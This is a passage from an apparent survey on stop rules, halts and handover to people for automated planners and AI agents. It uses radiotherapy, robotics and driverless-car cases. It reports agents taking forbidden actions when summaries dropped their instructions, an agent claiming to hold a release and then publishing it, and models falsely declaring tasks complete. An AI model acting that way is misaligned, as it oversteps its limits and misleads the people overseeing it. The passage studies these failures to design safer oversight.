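Bilal and colleagues give an agent four budgets, for tool calls, tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), time and risk. A program can easily keep running totals for the first three. The risk budget is harder to apply, because it allows a change only if

$$\Pr(\text{the change violates a policy}) \le \varepsilon$$

Someone has to estimate that probability from test cases with an independent way of detecting violations. The language model can't simply supply it.

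A simple counter can fail to stop a run if it counts only tool calls. Bilal and colleagues propose pseudocode, presented as a specification and not a tested system, that updates its counters when the agent calls a tool. An agent that keeps returning an empty plan calls no tools, so the counters never advance. The survey warns that such a run may never end unless another stop rule catches it. Counting every call to the model, including those that produce nothing, fixes this.

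Limits also affect models differently. RELAY allows each repair agent five builds, 70 turns and 600,000 tokens, and stops it after three invalid replies in a row. On 57 difficult builds, the token limit ended 26 runs by Qwen3.6-27B and 11 by the newer Qwen3.8-27B, which repaired two more builds than the older model.

The program around the model has to count the attempts, since a model that never sees the attempt number cannot apply a limit, as happened with SAGE. Similarly, when an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read, software often replaces it with a summary, which may omit the instruction to stop.

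In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such omissions in simulated workplaces. In one task, an agent inspects a failed software release and prepares to restore the previous version, but must not actually restore it. If a trial run fails, the agent must report the problem and wait for the person in charge. The trial run always fails, and a tool that would restore the previous version then becomes available.

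The researchers compared three versions of the history on four such tasks, with 100 runs each. Agents took no forbidden actions when they had the full history or a summary that kept the instructions. When the summary omitted the instructions, they took forbidden actions in 87% of runs. In a separate task, an agent reported that it was holding a release, then published it on the next turn.

The researchers deliberately left the instructions out, so the 87% measures what happens when they are missing, not how often ordinary summaries omit them. The four tasks also had the highest violation rates of a set of ten, which averaged 62%. In an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents with full instructions still took a forbidden action in 9% of the runs where one was available.

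Ying and colleagues recommend storing stopping conditions and approval requirements separately from the history, so that summarizing the history can't remove them. Their results also support a stricter design, in which the software keeps a dangerous tool locked until the right person approves its use, so the restriction would hold even if the model forgot every instruction.

### The stop action and the record

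When the trigger fires, the program must end the run and send the case to someone or something that can deal with it. RELAY selects the destination based on why the run stopped. If the failure is repairable but no rule applies, the case goes to an agent that works only on that build. If a missing download or a broken server is blocking the build, the case waits, because no agent could repair it. Depending on the model, agents restored 10 to 16 of 57 builds that the rules had left unrepaired.

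The record can also expose faults in the planner. In 583 of 6,201 attempts, RELAY found a matching rule but could not make the edit. Nourry and Higo inspected 124 of the affected cases and found that in 122 the rule referred to text or a position that did not exist in the file. If the system had recorded only that the build still failed, these cases would have looked like difficult builds rather than ones that needed better editing software.

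A model's explanation for stopping is weaker evidence than a measurement. In 28 cases, an agent stopped after reporting a missing resource or an infrastructure problem, but another model restored three of those builds. Other explanations may also have been wrong, because some of the builds that nobody repaired could have been repairable. The record should therefore keep the measured reason for a halt separate from the model's explanation.

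### Who may restart

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, shows why a stop rule must also limit restarts. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Because the machine delivered radiation rather than planning it, a wrong restart could injure someone immediately.

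The machine could stop treatment in two ways. A *suspend* required a complete reset, but after a *pause* the operator could continue with the same settings by pressing one key, "P" for "proceed". *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, explains that an operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

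In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, corrected a typing error in a patient's prescription. Her quick edit triggered a software fault that left parts of the radiation therapy machine with inconsistent settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the beam hit him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

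The prescribed dose was 180 rads, or 1.8 Gy. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 165 and 250 Gy in a small area. He died of complications five months later.

The operator's decision fit her experience. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years, and the machine's frequent stops had caused only inconvenience. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her training had also led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

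The limit of five restarts gave no protection in Tyler, where the operator pressed "P" once. *Accident Accounts* reports that an operator in Hamilton, Ontario, pressed the key four times in July 1985 after the screen showed that the patient had received no dose, so the limit didn't help there either. A limit on restarts is reasonable for minor faults, but "Malfunction 54" meant that the dose was either too high or too low. Nobody should have been able to continue with one key after a message like that. Premise 4 also failed, because the operator had neither the information nor the authority to do better than the machine.

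The clinic's decision to resume treatment was no safer. Staff used the machine for the rest of that day, and engineers who tested it the next day could not reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April without knowing the cause. Four days later, the machine displayed "Malfunction 54" again and gave another man a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist then took it out of service and worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault.

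Leveson and Turner also report that the older Therac-20 had the same software fault. Independent protective circuits kept its beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers. A clinic that cannot find the cause of a halt needs such independent protection before it resumes treatment.

Restarting a planning program can make its attempt limit meaningless. If anyone can rerun a halted request unchanged, a limit of six attempts becomes 12, then 18. A restart should therefore require an authorised person and a recorded change.

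### A complete rule for a radiotherapy planner

The pseudocode below combines these parts. A program outside the planner runs it and stores the counts with the request, so closing the software doesn't reset them. The limits are examples, and a clinic would need to set its own based on its records.

```
LIMITS    6 attempts, 3 hours, 2 faults, 2 stalled attempts in a row
PROGRESS  the total core violation falls by at least 0.5 Gy

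START(request)
 1  if the request is on hold: refuse to start
 2  if units, outlines or dose limits fail a check: HALT("bad input")
 3  if the planner fails today's test case: HALT("planner fault")
 4  if a calculation proves a conflict: HALT("infeasible", proof)
 5  mark = infinity; stalled = 0
 6  repeat:
 7     if attempts = 6 or time used >= 3 hours: HALT("budget")
 8     attempts = attempts + 1
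 9     ask the planner for new objective priorities
10     if its reply changes anything else: HALT("out of scope")
11     optimise the plan and calculate the dose
12     if there is no new dose:
13        faults = faults + 1
14        if faults = 2: HALT("planner fault")
15        go back to line 7
16     v = total Gy by which the plan misses its core constraints
17     if v = 0: send the plan for approval and end the run
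18     save the plan if v is the lowest so far
19     if v <= mark - 0.5: mark = v; stalled = 0
20     otherwise: stalled = stalled + 1
21     if stalled = 2: HALT("no progress")

HALT(reason, proof)
22  put the request on hold
23  save the reason, any proof, all results and the best plan
24  if the reason is "infeasible", "no progress" or "budget":
       send the case to the physician
25  otherwise: send it to the medical physicist
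26  end the run

RELEASE(request, person, change)
27  if this person did not receive the case, or nothing has changed: refuse
28  record the person and the change
29  set attempts, faults and time used to zero; remove the hold
```

The change on line 27 could be a new dose limit, a corrected outline or a repaired planner. After a budget halt, it could also be a signed decision to allow more attempts. Line 16 adds up violations in grays, so a clinic that also limits volumes would need to put all violations on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its limit.

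Suppose two requests each require a target D99 of at least 66.5 Gy and a spinal cord D0.1cc of at most 45 Gy. One request is infeasible because the tumour lies against the cord, and every possible plan misses the two goals by at least 4 Gy in total. The tumour and cord share no voxels, so the counting test on line 4 finds no conflict. The doses in this example are made up.

| Request | Attempt | Target D99 (Gy) | Cord D0.1cc (Gy) | Total violation (Gy) | Stalled attempts | Result |
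|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 1 | 66.9 | 52.0 | 7.0 | 0 | continue |
| Infeasible | 2 | 63.4 | 46.5 | 4.6 | 0 | continue |
| Infeasible | 3 | 61.9 | 44.8 | 4.6 | 1 | continue |
| Infeasible | 4 | 66.6 | 49.4 | 4.4 | 2 | halt: no progress |
| Feasible | 1 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 0 | continue |
| Feasible | 2 | none | none | none | 0 | one fault; continue |
| Feasible | 3 | 66.7 | 51.2 | 6.2 | 1 | continue |
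| Feasible | 4 | 65.8 | 46.1 | 1.8 | 0 | continue |
| Feasible | 5 | 66.6 | 44.7 | 0 | 0 | send for approval |

On the infeasible request, the cord fails at the first attempt, both goals at the second, the target at the third and the cord again at the fourth. Because the failed goals change with each attempt, a trigger that compared only their names would not fire. The total violation barely changes after the second attempt, so the rule halts after the fourth. The physician receives three plans that miss by about 4.5 Gy in different ways, which suggests how much the limits would have to be relaxed. The plans do not prove that this much is needed, because a better planner might come closer.

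The feasible request shows why the rule needs some tolerance. If a single stalled attempt triggered a halt, the run would end at the third attempt, two attempts before success. It would also end there if the rule counted the missing dose at the second attempt as a stall, because the third attempt would then be the second stall in a row.

### Stopping before an irreversible action

A radiotherapy planner can discard a failed attempt, but a robot that acts while it plans may do permanent damage before it reaches an attempt limit. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore apply a stop rule to each action. They tested it in a simulation of an outpost at the Moon's south pole, where a rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo.

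A language model proposes the rover's actions, and a separate program, the executor, decides which may run. The executor records each relevant fact as true, false or undecided. It settles facts using only a small body of trusted initial knowledge and later measurements, not the inventory or the language model's statements. Each action has preconditions, such as an empty delivery stand, and the executor handles the action differently depending on whether the rover could undo it.

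| What the executor knows | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| every precondition is true | run it | run it |
| some are undecided, none is false | run it as a test of the assumption | measure first |
| at least one is false | refuse | refuse |

If a reversible action fails, the executor won't rely on the same unverified assumption again until a measurement has shown whether it holds. Before an irreversible action, the executor looks for the quickest set of measurements that can settle every undecided precondition in time.

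In one mission, a power unit trips again each time the rover resets it. A module inside has failed, and the spare listed in the inventory is unusable. Working modules are available in units that are still powered, but removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover must get permission from Earth before removing one. While it waits, it can take the failed module out of the tripped unit, which is reversible.

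A run should end when measurements confirm that the rover has reached its goal, or when the executor enters a *certified hold*. It enters a hold if operators on Earth refuse permission, if it is too late to ask them, or if no measurements can show in time whether the action's preconditions are met. The hold identifies the blocked action and certifies that no policy relying only on verified knowledge could carry it out during the rest of the mission.

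A correct hold does not prove that the mission was infeasible from the start. In one set of three runs, Earth was due to set below the horizon 925 seconds into the mission. A reply took 308.5 seconds, so the rover had to send its request by 616.5 seconds. In two runs it did so and completed the repair. In the third, the language model did not propose the request until 723.5 seconds, and the executor entered a hold 0.1 seconds later. The hold was correct at that point, but the mission had been possible when it began. The rover could wait safely, unlike a car stopped in traffic, but the unit would stay without power and Earth would not rise again for 13.4 days.

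Huang and colleagues prove that the executor never carries out an irreversible action with a false precondition, however bad the language model's proposals or the inventory. The proof assumes that:

- the trusted initial knowledge is true;
- actions change only what their descriptions list;
- sensors are right whenever they give a definite answer;
- nothing changes between the last equipment reading and the action.

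The certificate also requires that a sensor without a deadline can check every precondition except permission from Earth and the equipment states that the executor reads before every action. The guarantee that every run ends in a verified goal or a hold is weaker. It also assumes that the goal stays reachable and that the planner finds a valid plan whenever one exists. A language model may not find one, so the executor also limits each run to 80 robot operations and 200 calls to the model.

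The executor carried out no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials with accurate sensors. The proof guarantees that result, so these trials mainly test the code. The 58 runs in a detailed physics simulation are more informative because their sensors were sometimes wrong. The language model proposed 19 irreversible actions with undecided preconditions, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor withheld all 23. With a rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe, the same language model carried out eight hazardous actions in 36 runs, such as handing over cargo onto an occupied stand.

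Of the executor's 58 runs, 48 ended with a verified goal and four in a certified hold, the two intended outcomes. The other six ended because the language model gave up. In five of these, an object had fallen where the rover could not pick it up, and in the sixth, the rover had completed the task but could not obtain the evidence to confirm it.

Requiring verification before every action, including reversible ones, was equally safe but slower. The median run under this rule took 1.5 times as long as the fastest successful run on the same mission, compared with 1.1 times for the executor. The stricter rule could also leave the rover with nothing it was allowed to do. To read an object's label, the rover needed an empty gripper, but it could not put down what it was holding until it had confirmed that a space was free. An exhaustive search found no permitted plan in 29 of 30 sampled states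 of this kind.

Older space software stops more readily. Two existing systems retried a failed step up to three times, then stopped and waited for new instructions. They completed none of the seven missions with unexpected faults or an occupied delivery stand, while the executor completed 20 of 21 runs of those missions. After engineers had learned of the problems and revised the procedures, the researchers retested the older systems on six missions. One completed four and the other completed all six.

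The main weakness is the reliance on sensors. In the detailed simulation, 0.7% of sensor readings were wrong. Simplified trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. Errors in those trials were independent, but one deep shadow at the lunar pole could cause errors in several cameras at once.

The Therac-25 had a similar weakness. It displayed a substantial underdose after a massive overdose, probably because the radiation had exceeded what its detectors could measure. A rule that allowed another beam whenever the measured dose was low would have permitted the second beam. A detector beyond its range should report the dose as undecided. Under the lunar rule, that would block the beam until someone had measured the dose another way.

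## Safe states and handover to a person after a halt

Whether the halted system is at least as safe as the running one (premise 3) depends on what it was doing when it halted. If a radiotherapy machine blocks its beam, the patient can get off the couch while staff look for the fault, but a car on a motorway can't stop and wait so easily. Whether the person who receives the case can do something the planner cannot (premise 4) depends on how much time, information and authority that person has.

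### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if a failure puts it into a safe state, where it no longer does its job but can remain without causing harm. A railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks is fail-safe. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, until it reaches a safe state or someone takes over. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because an aircraft has no safe state in the air.

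A planner that works days before treatment can be fail-safe, since a halt does little harm beyond the delay. A halt can do more harm once treatment has begun. If a patient loses weight halfway through a seven-week course and the planner halts while preparing a new plan, the clinic must either pause treatment or continue with the old plan, which may now give the spinal cord too high a dose. Unless someone has decided in advance which to do, the old plan may continue by default.

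A person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. Insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery rate therefore commonly keep delivering insulin at a preset rate when the automatic control fails.

### Handing over a moving car

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) specifies a handover second by second. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The 2023 text allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

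While the system drives, it must monitor whether the driver could take over. Within the last 30 seconds, it must have detected at least two different signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must begin a handover. It must also begin one if the driver's seat is empty or the seat belt is unfastened.

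1. **Transition demand.** The system asks the driver to take over, using a visual signal together with a sound or vibration. It also suspends any film or other entertainment on the car's own screens. If it knows about the problem in advance, as with a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds.
2. **Escalation.** The system keeps driving. After four seconds at most, it must make the demand more insistent and add vibration if it has not already done so.
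3. **Takeover.** The driver can take control by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Just holding the wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road.
4. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop, starting no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or the car's own lane. After a severe failure it may start this manoeuvre at once.
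5. **Restart.** The system switches itself off once the car has stopped, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the engine has been restarted.

The restart requirement is much stricter than the Therac-25's single key. The system must also keep working after it has asked for help, because a fail-safe design that switched itself off would leave the car with no driver. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds after the demand. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The automation may therefore have to drive for more than half a kilometre with a fault, or in conditions it cannot handle for long, although it can shorten this distance by slowing down earlier.

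The regulation also doesn't guarantee that the final position is safe. A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Premise 3 holds here only because the alternative is a moving car with no competent driver.

Fully driverless cars may have nobody on board who could respond to a demand to take over. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for these cars, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt from Regulation 157 any lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules.

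### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers define takeover time slightly differently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues found a mean of 2.7 seconds, although the averages from individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Ten seconds is therefore usually enough for a driver to begin responding.

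Many experiments give the driver only a few seconds to take over before a collision, which forces a fast response. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without any urgency. Half of them took longer than 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took about 26 seconds, by which time the car could already have stopped under Regulation 157.

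The driver's first input also comes well before they have full control. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver who takes the wheel after three seconds has completed the legal handover, but may drive worse than usual for another half a minute.

Part of the problem is that people who have only been watching don't know what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) called this the *out-of-the-loop* performance problem. In their experiment, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on it most understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. This matters less for a physician who receives a halted radiotherapy case and can spend half an hour reading the history. A driver has to reconstruct the situation while the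 car is moving, so premise 4 is weakest where premise 3 is also weak.

### A manoeuvre that left the safe state

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had nobody on board. It braked but ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from the investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

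| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over to the side of the road |
| within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, but the taxi is already moving |
| 5.8 seconds | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
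| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good |

The taxi dragged the pedestrian about six metres, at up to 12 km/h. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to reduce risk after a collision by either pulling the car out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on the type of collision. The software had registered a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay put. In its recall notice for 950 units, the US road safety regulator warned that extra movement after a crash can worsen injuries or cause another crash (NHTSA, 2023).

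The taxi was in a safer state when it first stopped, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second. If it had waited three more seconds, a person would have been connected before it moved. That person might well have stopped it, because the remote staff later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the software should have needed permission from the remote staff before moving, because it had lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. The lunar rover's rule for irreversible actions would have had the same effect, because nothing had confirmed that the space under the car was empty.

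Koopman also criticises the industry's term for the intended result, *minimal risk condition*. The term means only that the vehicle has come to a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal.

The taxi finally stopped because its software had a rule to slow down and stop when the car's measured movement did not match its commands. The trapped pedestrian was holding the vehicle back, which made one wheel spin, though the software never identified this cause. Without the rule, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. A stop action therefore needs its own stop rule, preferably one that uses different evidence from the decision that started the action.

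### When hundreds of cars ask for help

Staying put can also cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, sometimes after asking remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but also sent so many requests that a backlog built up and worsened congestion. Waymo then paused its service and directed the cars to pull over.

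According to testimony quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, the cars coped fairly well early in the power cut and made more remote checks as it lasted into the evening. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops may have happened elsewhere. The county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing instead refers to more than 1,500 stalled taxis. Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so this figure probably counts stops, with some cars stopping more than once.

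The consequences for other people are clearer. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars had to be retrieved manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. This is compatible with Waymo's statement to the state regulator in January that such obstruction happened in a "small number of instances", as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A stationary car may be safe for its passengers and still endanger a patient several streets away, so premise 3 has to include everyone the halt affects.

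Premise 4 failed for a different reason. The remote staff may have been able to help any one car, but they couldn't help all of them at once. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute. If the cars send 15 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach a person. Waiting cars send no new requests, which slows the growth, but they also block other cars, which may then need help.

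Testing a stop rule on one system at a time would not reveal this problem. Outsiders also cannot work out how much spare capacity Waymo had, because the company declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it had per car.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. Some taxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith also argues for a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation that still depends on a person.

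Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces requests for help but also removes some human checks. The effect on street safety depends on how often those checks prevented a mistake, which Waymo's account does not include. The company also promised better emergency procedures, and by the March hearing it had introduced a way of prioritising problems. But Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again on 4 July 2026, and the mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

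The same surge could happen on a smaller scale in a hospital. If a software update introduces a wrong spinal cord limit, every head-and-neck case might halt on the same morning. A physician who received 15 separate messages could spend hours on a fault that a physicist could fix once. The program that sends out halted cases should therefore group those that fail on the same constraint at about the same time.

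A long queue also makes another attempt easier to justify. In the earlier example, an extra hour in the queue would lower the required chance of success from one in 12 to one in 24. A radiotherapy planner can reasonably keep trying while it waits, because a failed attempt harms nobody, but a car should not enter an intersection it cannot judge just because the remote staff are busy.

### Tasks that halt halfway

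A software agent that halts may leave a task half done. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that send a request to an outside service and get no clear answer. If the request was to create an invoice, the invoice may already exist, may appear a minute later, or may never exist. Repeating the request could create a second invoice, and stopping could leave the customer without one.

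The researchers wrote 20 such tasks with 37 possible hidden situations in total, and ran several policies on each situation. One policy stopped immediately. Another looked for evidence first, waited if the evidence might become clearer, and then continued with any step that a safety check allowed.

| Result, out of 37 | Immediate stop | Check-and-wait rules |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe completion | 2 | 28 |
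| Goal met by the deadline, certified or not | 9 | 30 |
| Handed to a person | 0 | 6 |
| New safety violations | 0 | 0 |

A *certified safe completion* requires that the goal and all limits are met in every situation still consistent with the agent's evidence, and that no request already on its way can spoil the result. The two completions under immediate stopping were tasks that the evidence already proved complete at the start. In seven other cases, the goal was met by the deadline, but the agent had no proof.

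The measure gives no credit for handing a task to a person, and Zhu and colleagues did not simulate what that person would do next. The gap between 2 and 28 therefore shows how much work is lost when an agent stops and does nothing else, but it does not show that continuing is better than escalating. Three more elaborate policies also reached 28, so simple rules for checking and waiting were enough here.

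On these tasks, stopping was no safer than checking and waiting. That result depends on the safety check having a complete list of the ways each service might respond, including delays. Real services rarely come with such a list. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the tasks to illustrate particular problems, so 28 out of 37 is not an estimate of how often recovery would succeed in practice.

The study also shows a limit of premise 3 for software, because requests an agent has already sent continue after it stops. In one case, a request took effect after its authorisation had expired, and the agent had no way to cancel it. To halt safely, an agent may first have to find out what is still in progress.

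In a separate test, two small language models chose the actions themselves. Given only the evidence, they completed 9 of 58 runs with certification and never handed a task to a person, although they could have at any point. They also wrongly declared a task complete 218 times. When a planning program recommended each next step, the models completed 30 runs, handed four to a person and made 76 false declarations of completion. Like the planners in earlier sections, these models rarely asked for help on their own, so a separate program should be able to start the handover.

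### What the person needs to know

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a handover list the original requests, their known effects, what remains uncertain, the work still to do, the permitted next steps and the resources already used. When a plan fails numerical constraints, the person mainly needs to know which constraints fail, by how much, what the planner tried and which changes would be enough to meet them.

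*Coming Up With Good Excuses* (Moritz Göbelbecker and colleagues, 2010) sets conditions for "excuses", which are changes to the starting situation that would make an unsolvable task solvable. An excuse may not simply make the goal true, and a good one doesn't invite an obvious further question. If a robot cannot enter a locked laboratory that it could unlock with a key, "there should have been a key" is a better excuse than "the door should have been unlocked", because the robot could do the rest itself.

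In radiotherapy, the starting situation is mostly the patient's anatomy. A planner must accept it, but a physician can sometimes change it. In prostate cancer, for example, doctors can inject a gel that pushes the rectum away from the prostate, which lowers the rectum's dose. A planner could not achieve this by adjusting objectives, so the gel is a good example of what premise 4 requires.

Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019), try to make the reason for a failure easier to understand. Their method ignores as many details of the task as it can while keeping it unsolvable, then identifies a step that every plan would need and no plan can reach. For a robot whose only tool is shut inside the locker it has to open, the explanation would leave out everything else in the cabin and identify picking up the tool as the impossible step. A radiotherapy message can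 similarly list only the two or three limits that conflict and omit the other dozen.

A planner doesn't always need to calculate the smallest relaxation to find a change that would be enough. Each failed plan already provides one, because loosening the limits to the doses in that plan would make it acceptable. The message below uses this method for the made-up infeasible request from the previous section, in which the tumour lies against the spinal cord.

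```
PLANNING HALTED. No plan is ready for approval.

For example, if an automated planner halts before a patient's first treatment on Monday, it hands the decision to the prescribing physician and copies the medical physicist. The physician has until 12:00 on the preceding Thursday to decide. If nobody replies by then, the decision goes to the duty physician.

NOT MET TOGETHER
  Target D99           at least 66.5 Gy
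  Spinal cord D0.1cc   at most 45 Gy
  Every plan met all the other core constraints.

TRIED
  4 attempts in 80 minutes. The last two brought no real progress.

SAVED PLANS     Target D99    Cord D0.1cc    Total miss
  Plan 2        63.4 Gy       46.5 Gy        4.6 Gy
  Plan 3        61.9 Gy       44.8 Gy        4.6 Gy
  Plan 4        66.6 Gy       49.4 Gy        4.4 Gy

ANY ONE OF THESE CHANGES WOULD BE ENOUGH
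  Target 63.4 Gy and cord 46.5 Gy     (plan 2)
  Target 61.9 Gy, cord limit as now   (plan 3)
  Cord 49.4 Gy, target as now         (plan 4)

NOT KNOWN
  Whether a better plan exists. The planner has no proof that the
  two limits conflict, and smaller changes may be enough.

NEXT STEP
  Check the target and cord outlines first. Then change a limit,
  correct an outline, request a manual plan or allow more attempts.
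  The planner stays on hold until you sign one of these.
```

The deadline and the second recipient serve the same purpose as the four-second escalation in Regulation 157, since the patient is left waiting if nobody reads the message. The message also separates what the planner measured from what remains unknown. Without this distinction, a physician could easily take "halted" to mean "impossible" and give up more of the target dose than necessary.

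### Automation bias

Even a correct message can lead to a bad decision if the reader trusts it too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice instead of checking other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored the same instruments better.

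Wrong advice from decision-support software can also mislead medical staff. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that it raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Experience helped but did not fully protect them. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

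None of these studies tested the handover of a halted plan, but the risk is similar. If the message listed only plan 4, a busy physician might accept 49.4 Gy to the spinal cord without asking whether a small loss of target dose would be safer. Listing three options in order of plan number, with no default, makes it harder for the physician to approve a plan without making a choice. This may not be enough, because all three options depend on the outlines and the prescription being right, so the message includes a request to check the outlines before anything else.

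### Who may relax a core constraint

The planner should never relax a core constraint on its own, even when it has calculated exactly how far the constraint would need to be relaxed. In radiotherapy, that decision belongs to the physician who prescribed the treatment. A medical physicist can tell the physician whether a machine could deliver a plan, and can correct a faulty calculation, but should not raise the limit on the spinal cord. A dosimetrist can try other objectives within the limits. If the patient is in a clinical trial, the physician may also have to report the change as a departure from the protocol.

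Clinics can make some of these decisions in advance. For example, a clinic that follows the Italian guidelines could let its planner use the guidelines' minor variation for the spinal cord without halting, as long as the plan submitted for approval clearly reports it. The physicians would have authorised the relaxation when they wrote the rule, and the planner would halt only for cases that need a new decision.

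Deciding who has the final say is harder when a person advises a system remotely. Smith speculates that Waymo's remote staff may still have been able to reach the cars during the power cut, but that the cars' software rejected everything the staff could recommend. Waymo's own explanation was the backlog. A car that can reject instructions from its remote staff may protect people from a mistaken instruction, but it may also block an ambulance while someone who can see the problem has no way to move the car. Its designers have to decide which instructions the car may refuse and who can physically move it when it refuses.

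## False halts and missed failures

According to premise 5, the harm of missed failures outweighs the cost of false halts. A stop decision has four possible outcomes.

| Decision | The planner would meet every core constraint within its budget | It would not |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and escalate | False halt: a person takes over a case that didn't need one | Correct halt: a person takes over a case that did |
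| Continue | Correct continuation: no extra work for anyone | Missed failure: wasted attempts or a deficient plan |

The harm from missed failures varies much more than the harm from false halts. SAGE's fruitless dose calculations used up computer time, while a plan that overdoses the spinal cord can paralyse the patient if it reaches treatment. A good approval gate makes that less likely. Suppose a clinic would spend 200 hours of staff time to prevent one harmful treatment, and its reviewers catch nine out of ten deficient plans. A deficient plan that gets past the stop rule is then as bad, on average, as losing 20 hours of staff time, plus the time to replan. If the reviewers relax because the planner now has a stop rule, and catch only half, the 20 hours rises to 100.

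### When to act on a finished answer

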